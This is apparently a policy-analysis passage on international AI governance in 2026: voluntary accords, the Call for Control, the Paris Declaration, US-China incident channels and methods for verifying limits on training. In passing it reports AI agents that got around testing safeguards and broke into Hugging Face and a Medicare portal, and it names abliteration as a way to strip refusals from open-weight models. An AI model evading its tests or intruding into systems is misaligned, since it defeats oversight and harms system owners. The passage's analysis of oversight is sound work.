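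The accord is "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development. Meta joined, though its head had not been among the early supporters of Amodei's proposal, but promising to hire an auditor is a much smaller commitment than promising to wait.

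Anthropic's agreement with METR is the clearest step since then that fits the accord. But Amodei had committed to it more than two weeks before the accord was signed, so it can hardly be credited to the accord. Trump has praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he will leave the companies alone.

### The case against relying on governments

Trump's reluctance to regulate lends some support to technology reporter J.D. Capelouto's argument in *Why we can't rely on governments to handle AI safety* (2026), published three days before Amodei's essay. Capelouto quotes the China specialist Samm Sacks as saying that "cyber vulnerabilities don't map neatly onto state borders".

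Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China* was apparently prompted by the discovery of a flaw in WeChat, the app that more than a billion people, mostly in China, use to talk, pay and run businesses. Calif, a small Californian security company, used AI tools to build an attack that could take over an account within seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. The article describes how Calif told Tencent, WeChat's Chinese owner, whose engineers quickly fixed the flaw. An American and a Chinese company thus prevented a possible disaster without waiting for their governments.

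Calif and Tencent are a good example of companies cooperating, but cooperation was easy for them because Tencent badly wanted the flaw fixed and Calif lost nothing by reporting it. A developer that delays a frontier model, by contrast, may lose customers to competitors that do not. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, also called on the United States, China and others to work with private industry, though he considered it "the wrong lesson" to curtail AI development.

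*AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley*, in The Indian Express, takes the opposite view, citing OpenAI's break-ins. It calls for independent oversight and compulsory reporting but acknowledges that governments failed to notice the intrusions themselves.

### Would a slowdown protect the leaders or help outsiders catch up?

Critics on the American right and some smaller companies see the proposal as an attempt by the leading developers to protect themselves. Sacks called it a cartel. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits while a start-up cannot. It also argues that Amodei's first essay ignored liability for harmful products, which would cost Anthropic more. Aidan Gomez of Cohere said that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

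Amodei answers part of this criticism in his second essay, where he supports existing liability and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A law could also spare start-ups by applying only to developers of the most capable models. The critics' objection to the waiver is stronger, because executives who may lawfully discuss each other's release dates can use what they learn for profit. Having a government official attend these discussions would reduce that danger, especially if the companies had to publish what they agreed.

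Other critics have nearly the opposite fear, that outsiders would catch up. Which complaint applies depends on whom the slowdown covers. The companies behind the leaders gain ground if only the leaders slow down, but the leaders keep their lead if everyone slows down equally.

China is the most important outsider, and simple arithmetic shows how much its reaction matters. Suppose that Chinese developers are *L* months behind and that a slowdown delays American developers by *D* months. Because Chinese developers learn from American models, some fraction *r* of that delay also reaches them. The Americans then reach a given capability *D* months later than they otherwise would have, and the Chinese reach it *L + rD* months after that original American date. The Americans stay ahead if

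*r* > 1 − *L/D*.

Chinese developers trail American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. A six-week delay would therefore preserve the American lead even if China did not slow down at all, and Anthropic's pause posed little risk to it. A one-year delay would preserve the lead only if it also delayed Chinese developers by more than five months (42% of the delay), and a two-year delay only if it delayed them by more than 17 months (71%). The year or two that Amodei wants could therefore end the lead unless Chinese developers depend on American progress as much as ChinaTalk believes or China slows down too.

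Amodei proposes to increase *L* through tighter controls on chips, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. These could gain time, but they make his third step harder, and Beijing dismissed the essay as a "Cold War playbook". The New Indian Express cites a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, giving China evidence about incidents could do more to bring about a slowdown than another export control.

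Any agreement also needs something inspectors can measure. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Amodei compares his speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a successor model looks much like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference at Anthropic, but nobody has proposed a realistic way to place them inside DeepSeek.

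An older proposal, *Coordinated pausing* by Alaga and Schuett, does not require measuring speed. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and tell the others, which would then pause similar work until adequate safeguards are in place. Developers would have to agree only on the tests and what counts as failing. They would still need clearance from competition authorities, and a developer that hid a failed test could continue its work while its rivals paused.

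## The declarations of autumn 2026 and the idea of a UN institution

Developers that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and no single government can set the pace for all of them. In autumn 2026, political leaders tried to prepare common rules for frontier models through two texts that are not legally binding. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, and governments and companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November.

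### The Call for Control

The Call is short enough to fit on a page. In the version on the Finnish president's website, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They then made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
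2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross thresholds of capability.

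Only politicians signed, so they addressed the first request to companies that had promised nothing. The leaders wanted companies to make testing "mandatory" in their own protocols. They did not commit to requiring it by law, though most of them lead governments that could propose such a law.

Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, had a recent reason to support the second request. His office learned of the Medicare break-in two days before the Call appeared, and he told the public about the break-in three days after the Call.

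The third request is the most ambitious and would take the longest to fulfil. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch was referring to this kind of worldwide agreement when he warned that negotiations would take years.

### The Paris Declaration

Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November, some in Paris and some by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays the French presidency's communiqué, presents the meeting as a continuation of the G7 lunch at Évian. Eight foreign heads of state or government took part, as did Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and officials from the UN and the OECD. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the talks but did not sign. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the participant list included no official representative of the European Union, the only authority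 among US allies that can already fine a frontier developer under a dedicated AI law.

The Dutch government calls the text the Paris Declaration, and the Élysée published the same text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). It has three parts, on evaluation, responsibility and the sharing of warnings. The French presidency said it was the first declaration to unite companies' commitments to a coordinated international response. That is generous, since sixteen companies had made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024. The newer feature is that governments and companies signed one document with duties for both.

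### Who signed what

Official lists of the Paris signatories conflict. The Canadian prime minister's office named six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups on 9 November, according to *Kanada, Fransa, Norveç, Microsoft ve OpenAI yapay zeka güvenliği bildirisini imzaladı*, a Turkish news report. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society groups.

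The three extra governments may have signed after the Canadians compiled their list, which they said they would keep updating. But the nine countries on the Dutch list are exactly France and the eight countries whose leaders took part, so someone may have copied the list of participants. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first to endorse the text, which supports the Dutch list on at least that country.

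The 22 names on the Call's official list of 21 September represent exactly 20 countries, because two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* instead reported leaders from more than 20 countries.

| Signed | Governments on the lists of 21 September, 9 November and 10 November |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
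| Only the Call | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates; also the European Commission |
| Only the Paris Declaration | France; on the Dutch list also Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
| Neither | The United States, China, India, South Korea and most other countries |

France did not sign the Call, but it later hosted the meeting in Paris and cited the Call there as part of the groundwork. Both texts remain open to new signatories, so these groups may change.

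Both lists of companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, as well as the smaller firms Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit reported, and neither did any Chinese developer. Google is the most serious American absence because it competes directly with Anthropic and OpenAI at the frontier. If those two took a burdensome precaution because of the declaration, Google could skip it and gain an advantage.

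### The two texts clause by clause

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | Independent evaluators with "sufficient access" | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Common standards | Governments coordinate them | Governments, researchers and developers build a common framework for evaluation and risk management |
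| Publication | Transparent safety protocols | Non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and a public repository |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | Signatories are "committed" to sharing information and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutdown | – | Developers install ways to stop models under their control |
| Liability | – | Governments recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
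| Whistleblowers | – | Governments offer secure and confidential channels |
| New international institution | UN members explore creating one | – |
| Thresholds of capability | States meet when a model crosses one | – |

The Paris text covers more of what happens inside a company, while the Call goes further on what states might build together. The Paris signatories recognised that existing networks, including the international network of testing institutes, could help make evaluations more comparable, but they did not promise an institution that could check whether developers kept their commitments.

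The shutdown clause is the developers' firmest commitment. They "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms", without the qualifier "as appropriate". The clause expressly covers training and internal use, the settings in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal. However, each developer decides when to use the mechanism, and only has to be able to stop operations within its control, which excludes every copy of an open-weight model that others have downloaded.

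The developers only "acknowledge" a risk for those copies. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, for example by abliteration, which means altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. The text also includes praise for open-weight development. Several of the companies that signed publish open weights, and a stricter clause might have kept France's best-known developer, Mistral, from signing.

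Publishing evaluation findings in a standard format would be useful even without sanctions. Kenya's government, for example, could compare two models without trusting each company's own presentation. But the signatories set no date for the repository and did not say who decides which findings are sensitive. The text lists red-teaming protocols and stress-test results only as things the repository "could" contain.

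Governments made one fairly clear promise of their own, to protect people who report systemic risks on reasonable grounds. OpenAI's dismissals in October illustrate why such protection is needed. However, the US government did not sign, and American law would have to protect an engineer in San Francisco from losing her job, because a confidential channel in The Hague can't.

### Where the qualifiers are

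The sentence on independent evaluation contains two escape clauses, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that already gives some evaluators access can therefore argue that it complies without changing anything, and one that gives none can argue that access would not be appropriate. "As appropriate" also appears in the agreements from Bletchley and Seoul, where it left these decisions to the same companies.

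On incidents, the signatories declare themselves "committed" to early warning. In the next paragraph, which is much weaker, they "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope might be. They would have to find that a mechanism would help, agree on its scope and build it before anyone received a warning through it.

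The Medicare case is a good test of this wording. OpenAI waited 29 days after recording the break-in to write to Australia. If the Paris text had existed in August, OpenAI would have endorsed "timely" sharing, but with no deadline to define "timely". The text also creates no duty to warn a victim, and Australia has not signed it.

Another sentence sounds much stricter. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. This commitment is worth little to the public in a country until such standards have been written there. The EU has them, but government testing is voluntary in Britain and in the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

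### The complaint that it lacks teeth

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. Stanciuc also notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, each company can continue to decide for itself how dangerous a model may be.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents. He objected that voluntary promises need follow-up from regulators and had not worked before without it.

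Macron was more positive in public that day, saying the meeting had obtained commitments "from everyone" on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and holding developers responsible. "Everyone" can't include Bessent's government, which signed nothing. Supporters can make a better case from the text itself, in which the signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Companies that signed it will find it slightly harder to oppose all regulation later, though they can still object that any particular bill is unclear.

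CeSIA's criticism is right about enforcement. The companies risk only embarrassment if they break their promises, and the qualifiers make many breaches hard to prove. But the governments that signed can add penalties through domestic law. Canada, for instance, could make independent evaluation a condition of selling a frontier model there. If no signatory has turned any clause into law within a year or two, Martin-Bariteau's pessimism will be hard to dispute.

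### What the United Nations has already

The Call's signatories wanted a new institution to build on existing mechanisms. The UN has two that deal specifically with AI, both set up by the General Assembly in 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research but does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of all member states, as well as companies and other groups, first held in Geneva in July 2026.

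The panel's first report gave governments a good reason to want independent checks, since their experts depend on what developers choose to share. But the panel has no power to demand more information, and the Dialogue cannot impose rules. Even if the Dialogue could, the governments in Geneva might not have founded a strict institution, because safety was not their first priority.

The Security Council took up frontier AI on 23 September, two days after the Call. Altman and Amodei briefed it, according to the Associated Press. The Paris signatories later listed the meeting among the foundations of their declaration. The council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so it can't force either of them to accept inspections.

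The functions that the Call proposes for a new institution differ greatly in difficulty:

- **Setting standards** takes experts and a procedure for agreeing on a text. The General Assembly could create a body for this by majority vote, and countries could adopt its standards in their own laws without American or Chinese consent.
- **Enabling verification** takes access to models, records and data centres. The governments that have jurisdiction over those places would have to accept it, most likely by treaty. The word "enable" leaves room for a weaker body that only develops methods and trains inspectors.
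- **Convening states at a threshold** takes an agreed threshold and somebody who notices that a model has crossed it. Governments promised in Seoul to work on thresholds and never finished.

The last function also has a timing problem. An institution that relied on a test like AISI's Zero Energy would have convened its members about GPT-6 Astra only after the model went on sale.

### China's separate organisation

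Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and China wants its headquarters in that city. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. It is therefore closer to existing than the institution that the Call's signatories only want others to explore.

The two bodies could complement each other if the Chinese one concentrated on sharing technology and the UN one on standards and checks, but they could also compete for members. A country that mainly wants access to models and training for its officials has more reason to join an organisation backed by a major AI power than one whose task is verification. Chatham House sees China as strengthening a parallel system of international bodies while the United States withdraws from existing ones, such as the World Health Organization.

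Neither route solves the problem of a major power not taking part. The United States rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to submit its companies to an organisation that China founded. A UN body would at least include both countries from the start, but it would be limited to what both could accept.

### Chatham House's argument that only a crisis will do

Before either declaration existed, Chatham House argued that four barriers made international cooperation on AI "near impossible" under present conditions.

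The first obstacle is **geopolitical deadlock**. The United States and China both think advanced AI could give the country that leads an advantage no rival could match, so each fears holding back more than it fears the technology's risks. Other countries have not taken the lead instead. Many developing countries put access to chips, data and computing power ahead of regulation, and medium-sized powers worry that strict rules would make them lose access to the best models. The EU has also shifted its focus from safety towards competitiveness, under pressure from industry and for fear of American retaliation.

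The second barrier is **weakened institutions**. International bodies can't enforce rules on powerful states or companies, and spending cuts have left them slower and with less expertise. Because the UN usually works by consensus, its members tend to agree only to the minimum that everyone will accept. Chatham House thinks the panel and the Dialogue are considerable efforts but doubts that the UN can override the political will of its members.

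The third is **the imbalance between companies and governments**. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, hundreds of times what the EU set aside for its AI Act. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels also rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025. Governments do not always resist this pressure, and France and Germany themselves lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for general-purpose models.

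Chatham House calls the last barrier **knowledge collapse**. Governments need to agree on how large a risk is before they can agree on what to do about it. This is difficult because trust in science, media and public institutions has declined, countries have fewer values in common, and most evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that built them. Chatham House sees a sign of this in Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains more out of shared economic interest than principles.

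It concludes from these barriers that governments will probably not build a lasting system before a crisis. One may emerge only afterward, when doing nothing has clearly become worse for politicians than acting together.

### How the argument fares against the two texts

Neither the United States nor China signed either declaration, and neither declaration is binding, which is consistent with the deadlock Chatham House expected. The wording from Paris is also consistent with the imbalance between companies and governments. It twice qualifies any promise that would have let outsiders into a developer's business, and the developers kept their own discretion.

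Medium-sized and poorer countries behaved less as predicted. Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova joined the Call, whose signatories wanted verification, though it also warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They gave up nothing by signing, so this is weak evidence that they would accept worse access to models in return for stricter checks. Still, they evidently do not regard safety as a concern only for rich countries.

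The argument about knowledge needs the most revision. By September, leaders on five continents could agree at least that AI agents had escaped their tests and entered real systems, because the incidents had become public. Politicians in different countries may distrust each other's forecasts and still accept a police report, so incident reporting matters more to any future treaty than its modest place in the Paris text suggests.

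The claim about a crisis is harder to test. The attack on Hugging Face was at most a small crisis, and leaders responded within ten weeks by asking for an institution, not founding one. This is consistent with Chatham House's view, but so would almost any outcome short of a binding treaty be. If governments did sign a treaty, one could say that the consequences of inaction must have become serious enough. The claim would be wrong only if governments built a strong system while those consequences still looked minor, and there is no sign of that happening.

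Chernobyl supports the argument, since states adopted the convention on nuclear accidents only afterwards. The ozone treaties complicate it, because the preparatory work in the Vienna Convention helped states act quickly once they knew of the ozone hole. The declarations of 2026 could be useful in the same way if their signatories agreed now, rather than during a crisis, on what counts as a serious incident and how to evaluate a model.

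A crisis can also divide governments. After a serious attack by AI agents, they might well issue more orders like the American suspension of Anthropic's models in June before creating a common institution.

### The Dumfries House Principles

In September, King Charles III invited leaders of the AI industry to Dumfries House in Scotland to see whether they could support a common set of principles. The companies continued in confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, and on 4 December the King hosted the launch of the resulting principles at Buckingham Palace. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to set out human values and limits.

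The document sets out ten principles. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026) reports that one reserves decisions to kill, convict or deny someone care or liberty for people, who must make these decisions themselves and not just approve a machine's choice. Another is that "technical power confers no right to govern." The document also calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, attacks on critical systems and AI that copies itself without permission. Developers and the organisations that deploy their models share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to a line quoted in The National.

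The participants included companies missing from the Paris list. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), Google DeepMind and Nvidia helped to develop the principles with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Taking part committed them to little, because no company formally signed and the principles carry no reporting duty or penalty. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended the launch and said that such deep questions "cannot be left to technologists alone", yet his company has not joined the Paris text, in which governments ask something specific of it.

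The meetings may also build useful relationships. Charles hopes that those formed during the drafting will help companies put the principles into practice sooner. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar said much the same about the contacts made at Bletchley. By September 2026 he was Anthropic's head of global affairs, and he represented the company at Dumfries House.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain wants a stronger agreement from the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, which it will lead in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Leaders would agree it at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

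Burnham proposed four guardrails, listed in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands. The second and third guardrails closely resemble the Call and the Paris text, so Britain could begin with language that many governments have already endorsed.

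He was responding partly to a letter from AISI, which wrote that it was highly uncertain but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The week before, a cyberattack had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Burnham said AI tools had helped the attackers, whom investigators had not yet identified.

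AISI's expertise is Britain's best asset in these negotiations. The institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Burnham has offered its help to other countries. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's. But Britain's advantage depends on American companies, which can withhold their models, as Anthropic did in September.

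Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham's government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from parliament for stronger oversight. A common standard would spare companies from conflicting national rules, and a British law alone would cover few frontier developers. But Britain could legislate while it seeks agreement. AISI still has no legal power to demand a model, and Britain could grant it without the G20's agreement. Having its own law would also let Britain credibly ask other governments to legislate.

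The G20 has one advantage over the Paris meeting, because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus, so either can reject a clause it dislikes. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays an analysis by Politico, quotes a senior figure familiar with the British discussions who favours something like a "coalition of the willing". This would let Britain proceed with the countries that agree, but if the United States and China stayed out, the compact would have the same gap as the Paris Declaration.

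Accounts differ on how soon Burnham will test their willingness. The National reports that he intends to outline his ideas in Miami, where he takes over the presidency from Trump, but Politico's sources expect him to start with private talks and avoid any substantial move there. Amodei feared that AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months, a period that will end more than two months before leaders meet in Manchester. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until that summit to act.

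## The talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call for Control or the Paris Declaration, but in the same months they were negotiating with each other. Almost every frontier developer is subject to the laws of one of them, so an agreement between the two could cover more frontier development than a declaration with twenty signatories. By early December 2026 they had agreed to hold talks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but had published very little about how the talks or the warnings would work.

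### From Lima to Washington

The first agreement came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They arranged no inspections, but both governments have reason to keep the promise anyway, because letting software start a nuclear war would be reckless whatever the other did. Limits on frontier models are different, because each government thinks it would lose by holding back alone.

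Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to open a dialogue between their governments on AI. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, and both governments published the results at the end of Xi's state visit that week.

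The American column below is based on the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese column combines Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) with a commerce ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | Dialogue on artificial intelligence |
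| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | Before the end of November, after a first session in September |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two accounts agree on the substance but use different names, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, as the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) reported. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that nobody has built yet, and under that definition a channel for "super intelligence" incidents would not cover any existing model. American officials evidently mean existing models too, but an agreed definition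 would remove the doubt.

China had long called for broader rules under the United Nations. When a reporter asked whether a narrow warning system was closer to the American approach, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should be the main channel and said China was also willing to talk to Washington, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Trump was more restrictive about what he would share. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's average of seven months.

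### What the Shenzhen meeting added

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue aimed to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that officials were due to work out the details of the channel at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November.

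Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on the second day. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI*, 2026). The next day he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". WGCU found no information on what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

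Trump had also told the summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to the news agency Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants an arrangement that only the United States and China control, but they leave no obvious role for an independent inspector.

The most specific result concerned the military. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he limited the rule to "major" operations (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Only the broader version would clearly cover a drone choosing its own target. Either would go further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Xi's reported remarks were more general, so it is unclear which version China believes it accepted.

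Reports from Shenzhen mention no separate session of the dialogue, though both governments had promised one for November. Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, attended the leaders' meeting, according to Taiwan's United Daily News (2026), so they may have discussed AI there.

There is no public sign that the channel is operating either. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Berkowitz (2026) had already pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had specified which incidents would count. In New York, Bessent and He had discussed alerts for major incidents that affect national security. The break-in at Australia's Medicare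 portal might not have qualified, since the agent took no patient records.

Neither government has announced a role for companies. That is a serious gap, because in the summer of 2026 no American law required OpenAI to tell even the US government about break-ins by its agents.

Chinese developers are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP. In October outside researchers, not Tencent, reported that agents linked to the company had been seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged "unintended web-browsing behavior" but said it had found no deliberate targeting.

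### Chips, copying and open models

While Bessent was preparing the safety talks, his department was tightening the rules on chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempts companies based in the United States, and took effect on the day Trump met Xi. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

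Because Bessent is in charge of both subjects, he could offer China concessions on chips in return for safety measures, but a quarrel over chips can also easily stop the safety talks.

Under a separate limit on direct sales, the most advanced chip that American companies may sell to China, with a licence, is Nvidia's H200, which is no longer Nvidia's best. Infobae's *Donald Trump y Xi Jinping acordaron mantener el control humano* (2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped shipping that family of chips to China and that Bessent cited a shortage of Chinese orders. Trump admitted that if the United States refuses to sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". The controls may slow China for some years, but they also push its developers towards Chinese-made chips, which Washington cannot withhold or count.

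The United States also accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and China accuses the United States of wanting a monopoly, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). A common way to copy a model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The dispute makes joint testing harder because a rival with enough access to test a model properly may also collect enough answers to imitate it.

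China's open models compete for users worldwide, and Bessent wants more open American models in response. If both countries encourage open weights to win users, more of the warnings sent through the channel will be about models that nobody can withdraw.

Each government also believes, or at least claims, that restraint would help the other. Trump says regulation would let China overtake the United States. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist who thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

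In his September essay on slowing AI down, Dario Amodei wanted to keep the limits on chip sales but wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Two days later, China's foreign ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, used the phrase "Cold War playbook".

A Chinese negotiator would see Amodei's two requests as an offer to slow down together while China stays behind. That is a fair objection to the terms, but it doesn't address his warning about uncontrolled agents. China would have more reason to accept a slowdown if the United States relaxed some chip limits in exchange for inspections, but so far the United States has tightened them.

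### What each side could check

An incident channel can start without inspections, because at first each side needs only to send honest messages. A limit on training would need inspections from the start, because neither government would take the other's word that it was complying. But neither would let the other's inspectors copy model weights, which are a developer's most valuable secret. In much of the research on verification, researchers therefore look for checks that do not require the weights to leave the developer's control.

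*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The approaches overlap deliberately, so that a country that evades one check may still be caught by another.

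Yonadav Shavit had proposed a way to check training runs in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). A simplified version for two countries would have four steps:

1. Each country declares its large data centres and the chips in them.
2. Developers keep a record of each training run and give inspectors a fingerprint of it, a short code computed from the record. The code doesn't reveal the contents, but any later change to the record would produce a different code.
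3. Inspectors choose some records at random. A computer that both countries trust repeats small parts of the training and compares the results.
4. The inspectors learn whether the record is accurate and whether the run stayed within the limit. They never see the weights.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a developer secretly uses a fraction *f* of its declared chips for forbidden training, and inspectors can tell what a chip has been doing, then a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one offender with probability

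1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

For *f* = 1%, sampling 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching the developer. A chance that high would make even a moderate punishment effective in the earlier example of two developers choosing between care and speed.

The formula covers only declared chips, and a Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to an export offence. American export controls therefore give Chinese companies a reason to hide the chips an inspector would most need to count, so an agreement might have to include an amnesty.

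| Check | What a country would reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Location and rough size of data centres | They cannot show what the computers are doing |
| Visits to declared sites | Number and type of chips | Hidden sites |
| Fingerprinted training records | Size and timing of training runs | Both countries must trust the same computer |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whatever staff know and dare to tell | Staff may fear punishment |

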